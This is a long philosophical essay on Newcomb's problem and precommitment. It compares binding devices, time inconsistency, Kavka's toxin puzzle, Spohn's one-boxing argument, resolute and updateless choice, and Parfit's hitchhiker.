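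This helps to explain why some people choose one box. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, few of the students who chose one box followed EDT. After some discussion, many agreed that they would take only one box even if both were transparent, although EDT recommends taking both once the agent can see what is in them. They argued that committing to one box would make the million likely to be there. That is a good reason in Burgess's first stage, but Nozick's question is usually about someone in the second stage.

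Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, meaning that it is the best plan to make in advance but no longer the best one to follow when the time comes. The usual example, from Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's 1977 work, is a central bank that promises low inflation. If people believe the promise and set wages accordingly, the bank can cause a short boom by letting prices rise faster than they expected. People foresee this, so they expect high inflation from the start, and the country gets high inflation without the boom.

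| | The public expects low inflation | The public expects high inflation |
|---|---|---|
| **The bank keeps inflation low** | Second-best result | Worst result |
| **The bank lets inflation rise** | Best result | Third-best result |

The results rank in the same order as the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with the public as the predictor and low inflation corresponding to taking one box. Roman Frydman, Gerald O'Driscoll and Andrew Schotter pointed out the parallel in 1982. On this reading, standard decision theory can handle Newcomb's problem and doesn't need to be replaced. A person should commit to one box if they can do so before the prediction, but take both if they are choosing on the spot. People find the problem puzzling because they switch between these two points of view without noticing.

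The comparison is good and explains why a two-boxer can sincerely wish she had been bound, but it won't persuade a one-boxer. CDT already gives these two answers at these two times, and the one-boxer objects to the second. In most versions of the problem, the agent first hears of the boxes when it is too late to commit. It doesn't help her to hear that she should have committed earlier, and the advice to take both boxes now depends on the assumption that only causal influence matters, which the one-boxer denies.

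A one-boxer may also object that something is wrong with a person who would pay $979,000 on Monday to prevent a choice that she defends on Wednesday. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni replies to this sort of objection by treating the earlier and later selves as two agents who may share the same values. The later self chooses only what to do now, not a sequence of acts that includes Monday's, and she should choose what is best from her current position. If the two choices together lead to a certain loss, neither self could entirely control that result.

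### Is it a fault to need binding?

The most familiar example of binding is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens to distort what he wanted. The agent in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, wants money both before and after the prediction, and she may be clear-headed throughout. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argue that binding can be indispensable even to people like her, whose values never change. They defend CDT, and their main example does not involve prediction.

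Suppose Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she has answered every offer within an hour. She wants as much apple as possible, but above all she wants to stay in the Garden of Eden, which she must leave if she takes infinitely many pieces. She is sure that no choice affects later ones. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece gets her more apple, and one piece can't make the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and Satan expels her. If she could have bound herself at the start to take the first million pieces and no more, she would have had plenty of apple and stayed in the Garden.

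Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve has not chosen irrationally. They argue that people in situations like hers are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". A two-boxer can say the same about Newcomb's problem, at least when the agent hears about it before the prediction is made.

Eve's binding has to be extremely reliable, because even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independent of the others, would make it certain that she took infinitely many. In Newcomb's problem, a much less reliable commitment can still help. Suppose a commitment device has a 90% chance of holding, and an infallible predictor foresees whether it will. The agent's expected payoff is then 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100, which is $899,100 more than without the device.

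In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) generalises this defence and examines what else it would excuse. His Binding Principle is that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He finds that the principle helps EDT more than CDT.

Gibbard and Harper had argued that followers of EDT sometimes fail to get rich too. In their example, both boxes are transparent. A follower of EDT who sees what is in them takes both, the predictor foresees this, and she usually gets $1,000. Someone who would take one box whatever she saw would usually get the million. But a follower of EDT who can bind herself to take one box will do so before she looks, and then she too will usually find the million.

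Meacham finds the same thing in Arntzenius's baseball example. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win.

| | If she wins the bet | If she loses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| **She bets on the Yankees** | Gains $1 | Loses $2 |
| **She bets on the Red Sox** | Gains $2 | Loses $1 |

If a follower of EDT hears that she will win, she prefers winning $2 to winning $1. If she hears that she will lose, she prefers losing $1 to losing $2. Either way she bets on the Red Sox, so she can expect to lose $7 over the series. A follower of CDT ignores the announcement because it has no influence on the game, bets on the Yankees, and can expect to gain $7. A follower of EDT who could bind herself would commit to the Yankees before the predictor spoke, and would do as well as the follower of CDT.

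So binding removes EDT's losses in both games, but it doesn't always remove CDT's. Meacham imagines a Newcomb predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born. The agent can bind herself on any day of her life, but CDT never recommends it, because no day is early enough to influence the prediction, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A follower of CDT can usefully bind herself only until the predictor stops observing, while a follower of EDT in the transparent game can do so until she sees the money, which may be much later.

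If the Binding Principle is right, one-boxers can still ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. Meacham himself rejects the principle. He thinks it fails for reasons similar to those that undermine an earlier attempt to excuse decision theories by appealing to "mixed acts". Without the principle, both theories are open to criticism for the cases in which their followers predictably do badly. Defenders of FDT consider it an advantage that its followers don't need binding, since they take one box anyway when the predictor has modelled their reasoning.

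### Changing how people decide

A person could also commit herself by changing how she makes decisions in general. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) takes the position of a policy-maker who could teach a population to follow one decision theory, and asks which theory would leave people with the most money on average.

His model of Newcomb's problem is a causal diagram. Arrows run from each person's background, such as her age, sex and education, to her decision theory, her beliefs about the problem, her act and the prediction. Arrows also run from her decision theory to her beliefs, her act and the prediction. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction, because the prediction comes first.

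The important arrow runs from decision theory to prediction. Sjölander includes it because the predictor may measure things that her way of deciding influences, such as eye movements, body language or brain activity. If it does, teaching her another theory beforehand would change its prediction. A predictor that used only her age, sex and education would make the same prediction after the lesson as before.

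Let c be the probability that the predictor would foresee two-boxing if the policy-maker had taught everyone CDT, and e the probability if she had taught everyone EDT. Sjölander assumes that people's beliefs about the problem are correct and that the predictor has been accurate enough for followers of EDT to take one box. The averages are then

- everyone follows CDT: (1 − c) × $1,000,000 + $1,000
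- everyone follows EDT: (1 − e) × $1,000,000

CDT's followers do better when c − e is less than the small sum divided by the large one, which here is $1,000 / $1,000,000, or 0.001.

| What the predictor measures | c | e | Better theory to teach | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only age, sex and education** | Same as e | Same as c | CDT | $1,000 |
| **Brain activity, with 99% accuracy under either theory** | 99% | 1% | EDT | $979,000 |

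These sums equal the price of the binding device, for the same reason. Teaching someone EDT before the prediction makes her take one box, and whether she gains from this depends on how much the teaching changes the prediction.

The first row is a problem for EDT. Suppose people's backgrounds used to influence their decisions so strongly that the predictor did very well using background facts alone. A follower of EDT who doesn't know which facts the predictor used will treat its record as a reason to take one box. But if the policy-maker then teaches everyone EDT, the predictor will keep making the same forecasts, many of them will now be wrong, and each person will have given up $1,000 without gaining anything. EDT relies on how closely choices and predictions have matched, but whether the policy succeeds depends on whether changing how people decide would change the predictions.

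Sjölander also proposes a theory of his own, personal decision theory, under which each agent considers what an act would do for her in particular and not for the average person. It recommends taking both boxes too, so it does exactly as well as CDT if the predictor treats followers of the two theories alike. (One sentence in the paper lists "CDT or EDT" as the theories that recommend two boxes, but the equation that follows it shows that he means CDT and personal decision theory.)

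A policy-maker could sometimes do slightly better by teaching people to choose at random. Suppose the probability that the predictor foresees two-boxing is the square of the person's actual chance of two-boxing. The best policy is then to two-box with a chance of one in 2,000, which raises the average payoff to 25 cents above a million dollars. Nozick's rule against random choices would eliminate even this gain.

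Followers of CDT can accept all of this. In Sjölander's diagram, changing someone's theory before the prediction is made may change the prediction, but changing only her act never does, and taking both boxes always adds $1,000 once the prediction is fixed. He chose to compare theories from the point of view of a policy-maker, who acts before the predictor does. A policy-maker can use the result to decide what to teach, but it doesn't show what a woman who learned CDT years ago should do when she is already in front of the boxes.

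### What makes a commitment real?

A commitment can influence the prediction only if the predictor can detect it and expects her to keep it. The formula for the price of binding covers both conditions through b, the probability that the million will be there if she is bound. Suppose the predictor will foresee two-boxing unless it notices her device. If it has a 1% chance of noticing, the device is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $9,000. If it has no chance of noticing, binding herself loses her $1,000. She also gets nothing if the predictor notices the device but wrongly expects it to break, and so leaves the box empty.

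A commitment that exists only in words has the opposite weakness. If the predictor's scanner broke down, and it simply asked the agent whether she was a one-boxer, believed her answer, filled the box accordingly and left, almost any theorist would advise her to say yes and then take both boxes, for $1,001,000. A predictor that can read her brain will see that she doesn't mean it, which is why Gardner's readers could not expect to succeed by resolving to take one box and switching at the end. Viger and colleagues' comparison of a decision to a golf swing fits this case better than the ordinary version of the problem, because an agent who means to switch late already has that plan when the predictor examines her.

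Meacham separates two ideas of binding that people confuse. In one, the agent has an extra option, such as a device or a contract, that takes her straight to the result of a plan. In the other, she has no extra options but has the strength of will to do whatever she planned. He argues that strength of will doesn't help a strict follower of a decision theory. She would carry out a plan that agrees with the theory anyway, and she can't carry out one that conflicts with it and still be a strict follower. A woman who always does what CDT recommends at the time will take both boxes on Wednesday, however firmly she resolved on Monday to take one, and a good predictor will know this about her.

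A contract avoids this difficulty because it changes the payoffs. Suppose that before the prediction she signs an agreement to pay a friend $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Taking the second box will then gain her $1,000 and cost her $2,000, so CDT will recommend one box. Any penalty above $1,000 would work, and she never pays it if she takes only one box. On Wednesday she still deliberates as usual and finds a good reason to take one box, so the contract is a precommitment that does not bind her in the strict sense.

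The contract must still be in force when she chooses, though. Once the predictor has filled the box, she could offer her friend $400 to tear up the agreement. The friend would get $400 instead of nothing, and she would take both boxes and keep $600 of the extra $1,000. Both would gain, so a predictor that understood them would expect the deal and leave the box empty. She needs to owe the penalty to someone who won't bargain, or to make the contract impossible to cancel.

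### Intending what one will have no reason to do

In 1983, the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle about a person who can commit herself only by forming an intention. A billionaire shows her a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money, and she is free to change her mind after she is paid.

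In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a person is offered a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. She knows at midnight that by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and that drinking the toxin will only make her ill. Kavka thought that a rational person who knows she will have no reason to drink can't intend to, any more than she can intend something she is sure she won't do. So she doesn't get the money, even though forming the intention looks easy.

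Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, notes that the toxin puzzle resembles Newcomb's problem, and says that in both, someone can have a reason to *intend* an act without having a reason to *do* it. Drinking the toxin corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. Each act would leave the agent worse off and would come after it was settled whether she gets the million, but she would benefit from being the sort of person who was going to do it.

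The puzzles differ in what earns the money. The billionaire pays for the intention, so a woman who sincerely intended at midnight to drink the toxin but lost her nerve at noon would keep her million. Newcomb's predictor pays for the act it foresees, so an equally sincere intention to take one box would earn her nothing if the predictor could tell she would abandon it. Newcomb's agent, unlike Kavka's, therefore needs her intention to last until she has made her choice.

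David Gauthier thought that a rational person could form such an intention and keep it. In his view, she should judge her acts as parts of her whole life, and her life goes better if she forms the intention, receives the million and drinks the toxin than if she never forms the intention. She can't form it while planning to abandon it, so she can't get the money and stay well. When the afternoon comes, she should choose the best act compatible with her commitment, which is to drink.

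Kavka's defenders will object that drinking the toxin makes her ill for nothing, since the money is already in the bank. If Gauthier answers that drinking was part of the plan that earned the money, they will reply that she already has it and loses nothing by dropping the plan now. Two-boxers argue in much the same way for taking the $1,000. Gauthier's argument therefore requires that past commitments are themselves reasons to act, even when keeping them no longer brings about anything good. If they are, a woman who sincerely resolved before the scan to take one box has a reason to do so that CDT leaves out, and she needs no device to make her keep her resolution. But a woman who had never heard of the boxes before the scan made no such resolution, so Gauthier's argument, as it stands, gives her no reason to leave the $1,000.

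## Without an earlier commitment, should one act as if one had made it?

A woman who first hears of the boxes after the brain scan has no earlier resolution to keep. But she can work out that she would have resolved to take one box if someone had warned her in time. Some philosophers think she should take one box anyway, as if she had committed herself. They give different reasons, and they disagree about what she has to think or want when she chooses.

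### Committed without knowing it

People usually commit themselves visibly, for example by announcing a plan in public or handing over a deposit. Chris_Leong's LessWrong wiki page *Pre-Commitment* calls these steps formal precommitments and contrasts them with effective precommitment. In a deterministic world, everyone is effectively precommitted to whatever they are going to do, because an observer who knew enough about them and their surroundings could predict it. They need not have made a promise or used a device to bind themselves, or even know that they are precommitted.

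A signed contract would make the agent's choice easier to foresee, but a perfect predictor can foresee it without one. If the agent takes one box, she learns that she was always going to do so and that the predictor therefore filled the box. According to Chris_Leong, two-boxers typically think the million is out of her reach once the prediction has been made, while one-boxers think anyone who takes one box will find it was within reach all along.

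This can't be the whole case for taking one box, because if she takes both, she likewise learns that she was effectively precommitted to taking both. Before she chooses, she knows only that the predictor has foreseen her choice, whichever it is. She still needs a reason to prefer the act she would be glad to find herself committed to. EDT gives her a reason, since taking one box would be good news about the money. A follower of CDT will reply that she gains nothing by taking one box, even though it pays to be the kind of person who does.

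In another blog post, Pruss (2010) separates these two claims with the example of Tamara, who takes both boxes and gets $1,000. He asks what she would have got in each of two alternative cases.

| What is different | What Tamara would have got |
|---|---|
| **She has a disposition to take one box in cases like this** | $1,000,000 |
| **She takes one box on this occasion, after the same prediction** | $0 |

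So whether Tamara should have the disposition is a separate question from whether she should take one box. Anyone who thinks she should act as if she had committed herself has to explain why a good answer to the first question also answers the second.

### A decision made before the scan

Wolfgang Spohn became a committed two-boxer in 1976, but he later came to think that the usual excuse for two-boxers, that the predictor rewards irrational people, sounded "self-pitying". In Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, he argues that a follower of CDT should take one box:

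1. The act and the prediction match, but neither causes the other, so something else must cause both.
2. The act comes from the agent's decision, by which Spohn means the whole set of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention.
3. The predictor may be detecting this decision. If so, the decision causes both the act and the prediction.
4. Deciding on one box then causes the predictor to fill the box, so CDT recommends it.

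Ellery Eells, who used the metatickle defence, put the common cause further back. The two accounts look like this as diagrams:

- **Eells:** prediction ← hidden factor → decision → act
- **Spohn:** prediction ← decision → act

Eells's diagram leads a self-aware agent to take both boxes. In Spohn's diagram, her decision influences what is in the box, so if the predictor detects it correctly 99% of the time, deciding on one box has an expected value of $990,000 under CDT and deciding on both has an expected value of $11,000.

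Spohn compares this to a variation on the smoking problem. In the original, where a gene causes the cancer, he sees no point in refusing a cigarette. In the variation, the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by a route that doesn't involve smoking. Spohn thinks a rational person who knew this would not have the desire, and so would not smoke. He denies that he has become a follower of EDT, because he gives different advice in the two cases.

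The argument works only if the decision comes before the scan. In the toxin puzzle, the billionaire asks for an early decision, and Spohn thinks a person can make one if she also rules out reconsidering it. The next day she drinks the toxin without further thought. Newcomb's agent, however, seems to decide only when she is in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. Similarly, people who have never wondered whether there are polar bears in Africa have still had a settled view about it for years. He admits that this suggestion may be the weak part of his account.

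It does seem weak, because someone who has never multiplied 37 by 43 can work out that the answer is 1,591 even though she didn't believe it beforehand. Newcomb's problem is more like the multiplication than the polar bear example, since many people change their minds several times before settling on an answer. If the agent hasn't settled on one before the scan, the predictor can detect only the traits that will later lead her to her decision, and these are Eells's hidden factor. If a phone call after the scan had changed her decision, the prediction would have been the same, so her decision did not cause it.

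Spohn's own account of deciding makes this harder to answer. He describes a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and changes her mind two weeks later. An observer can say she decided twice. But Spohn argues that she could not have regarded her promise as a real decision while expecting to decide again. It seems to follow that an agent who regards the choice of boxes as still open can't also think she made it long ago. To follow Spohn's advice, she has to stop choosing and look for a decision she has already made.

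*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also concludes in favor of one-boxing but uses a different model, which adds the agent's non-causal knowledge to an ordinary causal diagram.

### Plans, dispositions and policies

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice is about people who have to carry out an unwelcome part of a plan they made. A planner who expects to waver can spend resources on a device that will hold her to the plan. A resolute person saves those resources by doing what she planned. *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a critical chapter on the theory, explains that she must be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she acts on it. Planning saves resources that she values at both times.

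McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, says that a rational agent never acts against the preferences she has between acts when she chooses. A resolute woman who planned on Monday to take one box still wants to do so on Wednesday because it is part of her plan, so she doesn't have to force herself. Considering the sums alone, she would still rather have $1,001,000 than $1,000,000.

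David Gauthier's theory of constrained maximisation concerns a person's character, whether or not she has made a plan. A constrained maximiser is disposed to cooperate with people whom she expects to cooperate with her, even when she could gain by cheating them. McClennen illustrates the difference with two players who play the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times. A player who always maximises her own payoff may cooperate for a while, but she will cheat in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. A constrained maximiser will cooperate in the last round too if she expects the other player to be like her. She gets less in that round than she would by cheating, but her disposition gains her more than she loses, because it makes other people willing to deal with her.

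In updateless choice, a view developed mostly on LessWrong, the agent follows the policy that would have looked best before she learned anything about her situation. A policy is a rule for what to do in response to each thing she might observe. She needs neither an earlier plan nor a suitable character, and she can work out which policy to follow while standing in front of the boxes.

| View | What the agent must do when she acts | If she never made a plan |
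|---|---|---|
| **Spohn** | Carry out a decision she made before the scan | She may have been committed all along |
| **Resolute choice** | Prefer the planned act because it is part of the plan | She has nothing to keep to |
| **Constrained maximisation** | Act on a disposition that benefits her, though this act costs her money | She should take one box if she already has the disposition |
| **Updateless choice** | Follow the best policy, even if what she now knows counts against it | She works out the policy now |

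So only updateless choice requires every latecomer to take one box. Resolute choice could require the same if it covered plans that a person would have made, but then it would lose its main attraction. A woman can see abandoning her plan as a failure to cooperate with her earlier self, but if she never made a plan, she lets nobody down by taking the $1,000.

### When the million is in plain sight

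Transparent boxes show how far these views depart from EDT. Once the agent can see the million, EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes, since neither act tells her anything new about the contents. An updateless agent may still leave the $1,000, depending on what the predictor was trying to foresee. Consider two predictors:

- The lenient predictor fills the box if it foresees that she would take only that box on seeing it full.
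- The strict predictor fills the box only if it foresees that she would take only that box whether she saw it full or empty.

Each is right 99% of the time about whether she meets its condition. The four possible policies have the following expected payoffs.

| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Lenient predictor | Strict predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes one** | **Takes one** | $990,000 | $990,000 |
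| **Takes one** | **Takes both** | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| **Takes both** | **Takes both** | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| **Takes both** | **Takes one** | $10,010 | $10,010 |

With the lenient predictor, the best policy is to leave the $1,000 if the million is there and take it if the million is missing. With the strict predictor, the best policy is to take only the million-dollar box, whatever is in it. About one in a hundred people who follow this policy will see that the box is empty, and they are still supposed to leave the $1,000 and get nothing.

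A defender of updateless choice will say that this is a small price for a policy that earns $990,000 on average, and that anyone who made an exception for empty boxes would almost always find the box empty. That explains why a person would want to have the policy beforehand. It gives the woman looking at an empty box much less reason to follow it, since she knows that the policy has failed for her. McClennen requires that a person be able to defend a plan when she acts on it as well as when she makes it, which seems to release this woman from the policy.

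If the lenient predictor can't be wrong, an agent who sees the million can infer that she will leave the $1,000, and so learns of her effective precommitment before she acts. In Fernandes's account of deliberation, she then has nothing left to decide. A determined two-boxer will never see the million, so it is odd to ask what she should do when she sees it. Chris_Leong suggests that an agent in such a case can commit to a response to an *input* rather than to an act in a real situation. The predictor can give a program the input "the box is full" and see what it returns, even if nobody will ever fill the box.

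### The traveller who is already home

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a similar problem without a superhuman predictor. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Paying her once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he would break the promise. She can see this in his face and leaves him there for the night.

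Deciding to pay would benefit the man, because she would then trust him. But Parfit argues that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. As long as the man knows that he never acts against his own interests, he knows that he won't pay, so he can't decide to. He would have been better off as a trustworthy person.

Later writers raised the stakes, and in Arbital's online explanation of the problem, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller will die if the driver leaves him. If he values his life at $1,000,000 and the driver wants $1,000, the problem has much the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In the city, he can see that he is alive, just as the agent in Newcomb's problem can see the million. A follower of CDT will reason that nothing he does now can put him back in the desert, so he won't pay. A driver who foresees this won't pick him up. A follower of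 EDT won't pay either, because refusing is not evidence that he is still in the desert.

The driver only has to be fairly good at reading faces. Let r be the chance that she rescues a man who would pay, and s the chance that she rescues one who wouldn't. Being willing to pay is worth

(r − s) × $1,000,000 − r × $1,000.

If she is always right, this is $999,000. If she rescues 60% of those who would pay and 40% of those who wouldn't, it is still $199,400.

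The traveller has moral reasons to pay that have nothing to do with the driver's ability to read him: he made a promise, and she saved his life. Most people's judgment that he should pay therefore may not support the views on which he should. To remove those moral reasons, suppose instead that she found him unconscious, studied his diary, and drove him to the city because she concluded that he was the sort of man who would burn $1,000 on learning that his rescue had depended on it. He wakes up with $1,000 in his pocket and learns why she rescued him.

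This man is in the same position as Newcomb's latecomer, and it is much less obvious that he should burn the money. Resolute choice doesn't require him to, since he had no plan, but updateless choice does. Some people will still feel that he should, but the strong intuition about the original traveller seems to come largely from the promise and the debt.

### Can a good disposition lead to an irrational act?

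Parfit thinks that the traveller had good reason to become trustworthy, but that in terms of self-interest it would still be irrational for him to pay. To show that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it, he uses an example from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe, and will probably kill them all even if he does. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only leave. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

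In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) uses this distinction against Gauthier's view that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the agent. In Parfit's test case, two people who can read each other's intentions share a desert island. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a careless moment, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Should the second man refuse?

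Gauthier at first accepted that he should, but later revised his view. Parfit sets out three versions of the view. The table applies them to the coconut and traveller cases, on the assumption that the traveller became trustworthy because he expected to benefit.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if ... | The coconut | The traveller in the city |
|---|---|---|
| **A: you acquired it because you reasonably expected it to improve your life** | Refuse and die | Pay |
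| **B: you have reason to think that acquiring it did improve your life** | Refuse and die, if the disposition once saved your life | Pay |
| **C: you have reason to think that having it is improving your life now** | Hand over the coconut | Keep the money |

Version C avoids a pointless death, but it lets the traveller cheat the driver, because his trustworthiness stopped benefiting him when he got home. It also lets the woman who can see the million take the extra $1,000, because her disposition to leave it helped her only while the predictor was studying her. Gauthier needs version A or B to tell her to leave the $1,000, and with either one he has to accept some deaths over coconuts. Updateless choice leads to the same result as version A if ignoring every threat looked like the best policy in advance.

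The LessWrong discussion *desirable dispositions and rational actions* includes a reply to Parfit's distinction. A program would benefit from taking both boxes if the predictor had foreseen one-boxing. But it could take both only by following some instruction in its code, and the predictor would have read that instruction and left the box empty. Nobody can have the one-boxing disposition and also take both boxes, so on this view there is no point in assessing the act separately from the disposition.

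Parfit rejects a similar defence. If a man's disposition makes it causally impossible for him to hand over the coconut, that doesn't make it rational for him to die. Someone stopped only by his own desires and dispositions could have acted differently in the sense that matters when we judge his act. Otherwise determinists would have to say that nobody ever acts irrationally. This seems right, and it means that effective precommitment doesn't justify an act. A woman who was always going to take one box, or always going to take both, may still have been wrong to do so.

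Gauthier also argued that anyone who accepts a policy must accept the acts it requires. He was discussing nuclear deterrence, about which David Lewis had said that it could be rational to intend to retaliate against an attack but irrational to retaliate. Parfit sides with Lewis, because such a policy can succeed through the intention or disposition alone, and the acts are unwelcome side effects. This is plausible for deterrence, where a successful threat is never carried out. It is less clear for Newcomb's problem, because the predictor is predicting the act. An infallible predictor rewards a disposition to take one box only if the person goes on to take one box. Even so, the act comes too late to cause the reward, so a follower of CDT can still regard it as a side effect.

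Another argument for Gauthier's view is that it must be correct if the standard theory of self-interest implies that people should believe it, because they would be better off doing so. Shelly Kagan objected that the standard theory can't show this. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, since the two are incompatible. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies people should believe. The same objection applies to the argument that one-boxing must be rational after the prediction because followers of CDT would turn themselves into one-boxers before it if they could.

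A one-boxer can still defend herself under Parfit's position. His character Kate is a novelist who cares so much about her books that she works until she collapses. She thinks overworking is irrational, but if she cared less about her books, she would be bored and less happy overall. Kate can say that she is not an irrational person, even though she sometimes acts irrationally, because it would be irrational to give up the desires that make her do it. A one-boxer with $1,000,000 could say the same about leaving the $1,000 behind.

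### Is it too late to become a one-boxer?

Suppose a lifelong two-boxer hears these arguments in front of the boxes, finds them convincing, and takes only one box. If the predictor could deduce her choice, it foresaw the arguments and their effect on her, so she will find the million even though the prediction came before she changed her mind. She was effectively precommitted to one box even while she sincerely defended taking two, because she was already going to convert.

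The outcome is different if she changed her mind because of something the predictor couldn't foresee. For example, a stranger the scan gave no hint of might explain updateless choice to her on the way to the boxes. The predictor has left the opaque box empty, so she takes only that box and goes home with nothing when she could have had $1,000. She may not know whether the predictor could have foreseen her change of mind, which gives a follower of EDT another reason to estimate how often the predictor is right about people like her. A follower of CDT will say that it makes no difference, since either way she changed her mind after the predictor had filled the box or left it empty, and doing so cost her $1,000.

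Schwarz objects that a bound agent doesn't decide anything. This objection applies to Spohn's agent in the toxin puzzle, who drinks without reconsidering. It applies less well to the other views, because a resolute agent acts on what she prefers at the time, and an updateless agent deliberates about policies and could reach a different conclusion.

Schwarz recognises that the idea can develop in this direction. One might first advise people to become agents who blindly do whatever successful agents do in the same situation, and then say that they can instead deliberately choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to perform. He thinks this leads to a family of theories that includes FDT, Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", and a "cohesive expected utility theory" that Meacham has considered. Agents who follow these theories do make decisions, but the theories' defenders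 can no longer rely on the uncontroversial point that binding oneself in advance would be beneficial. They need to show that it is rational to choose in this way, and a natural argument is that people who do so end up better off.

### Predictors who reward two-boxers

Schwarz answers that argument with Newcomb's Revenge, in which the demon rewards people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. If neither the predictor nor the demon makes mistakes, the payoffs are as follows.

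| What she would do in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

So neither disposition is best against every predictor. Defenders of FDT may object that the demon is unfair because it punishes people for what they would do in a different game. Schwarz replies that both games favour people with a certain disposition, and he sees no reason to call one fairer than the other. But in Newcomb's problem, the prediction is about the choice the agent is now making, so she can at least ask whether the two are linked. In the Revenge game, her present choice has no such link with the money, and everyone takes both boxes. This difference matters to a defender of FDT, but it doesn't help someone who claims only that one-boxers end up richer.

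The reply that such demons are rarer than people who reward trustworthiness works even if they are only slightly rarer. The one-boxing disposition has the higher expected payoff as long as a person is less than 99.9% as likely to meet the demon as to meet Newcomb's predictor. Rewards for trustworthiness are also common because the people who give them benefit. The driver in the desert gets her fee, and an employer who can spot honest people loses less money.

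But Newcomb's predictor doesn't benefit from giving away a million dollars, so the frequency of ordinary trust is little evidence of how often anyone will meet such a predictor rather than the demon. Ordinary trust also tends to involve a promise and the prospect of future dealings. Parfit points out that people sometimes have to keep an old agreement while negotiating a new one. Keeping their word then benefits them directly, so CDT can recommend it. The reply is good advice for parents who want their children to prosper, but it gives little support to leaving $1,000 behind when nobody has asked for a promise and the predictor has gone.

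The demon is also a problem for updateless choice. Suppose that, before learning anything, the agent would have thought the demon twice as likely as Newcomb's predictor. The best policy was then to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She now faces that problem and is certain that she is dealing with the predictor. An updateless agent must ignore this and take both boxes, and she gets only $1,000 because the predictor foresaw her choice. Updateless choice therefore recommends taking one box only if the agent's earlier expectations favoured doing so.
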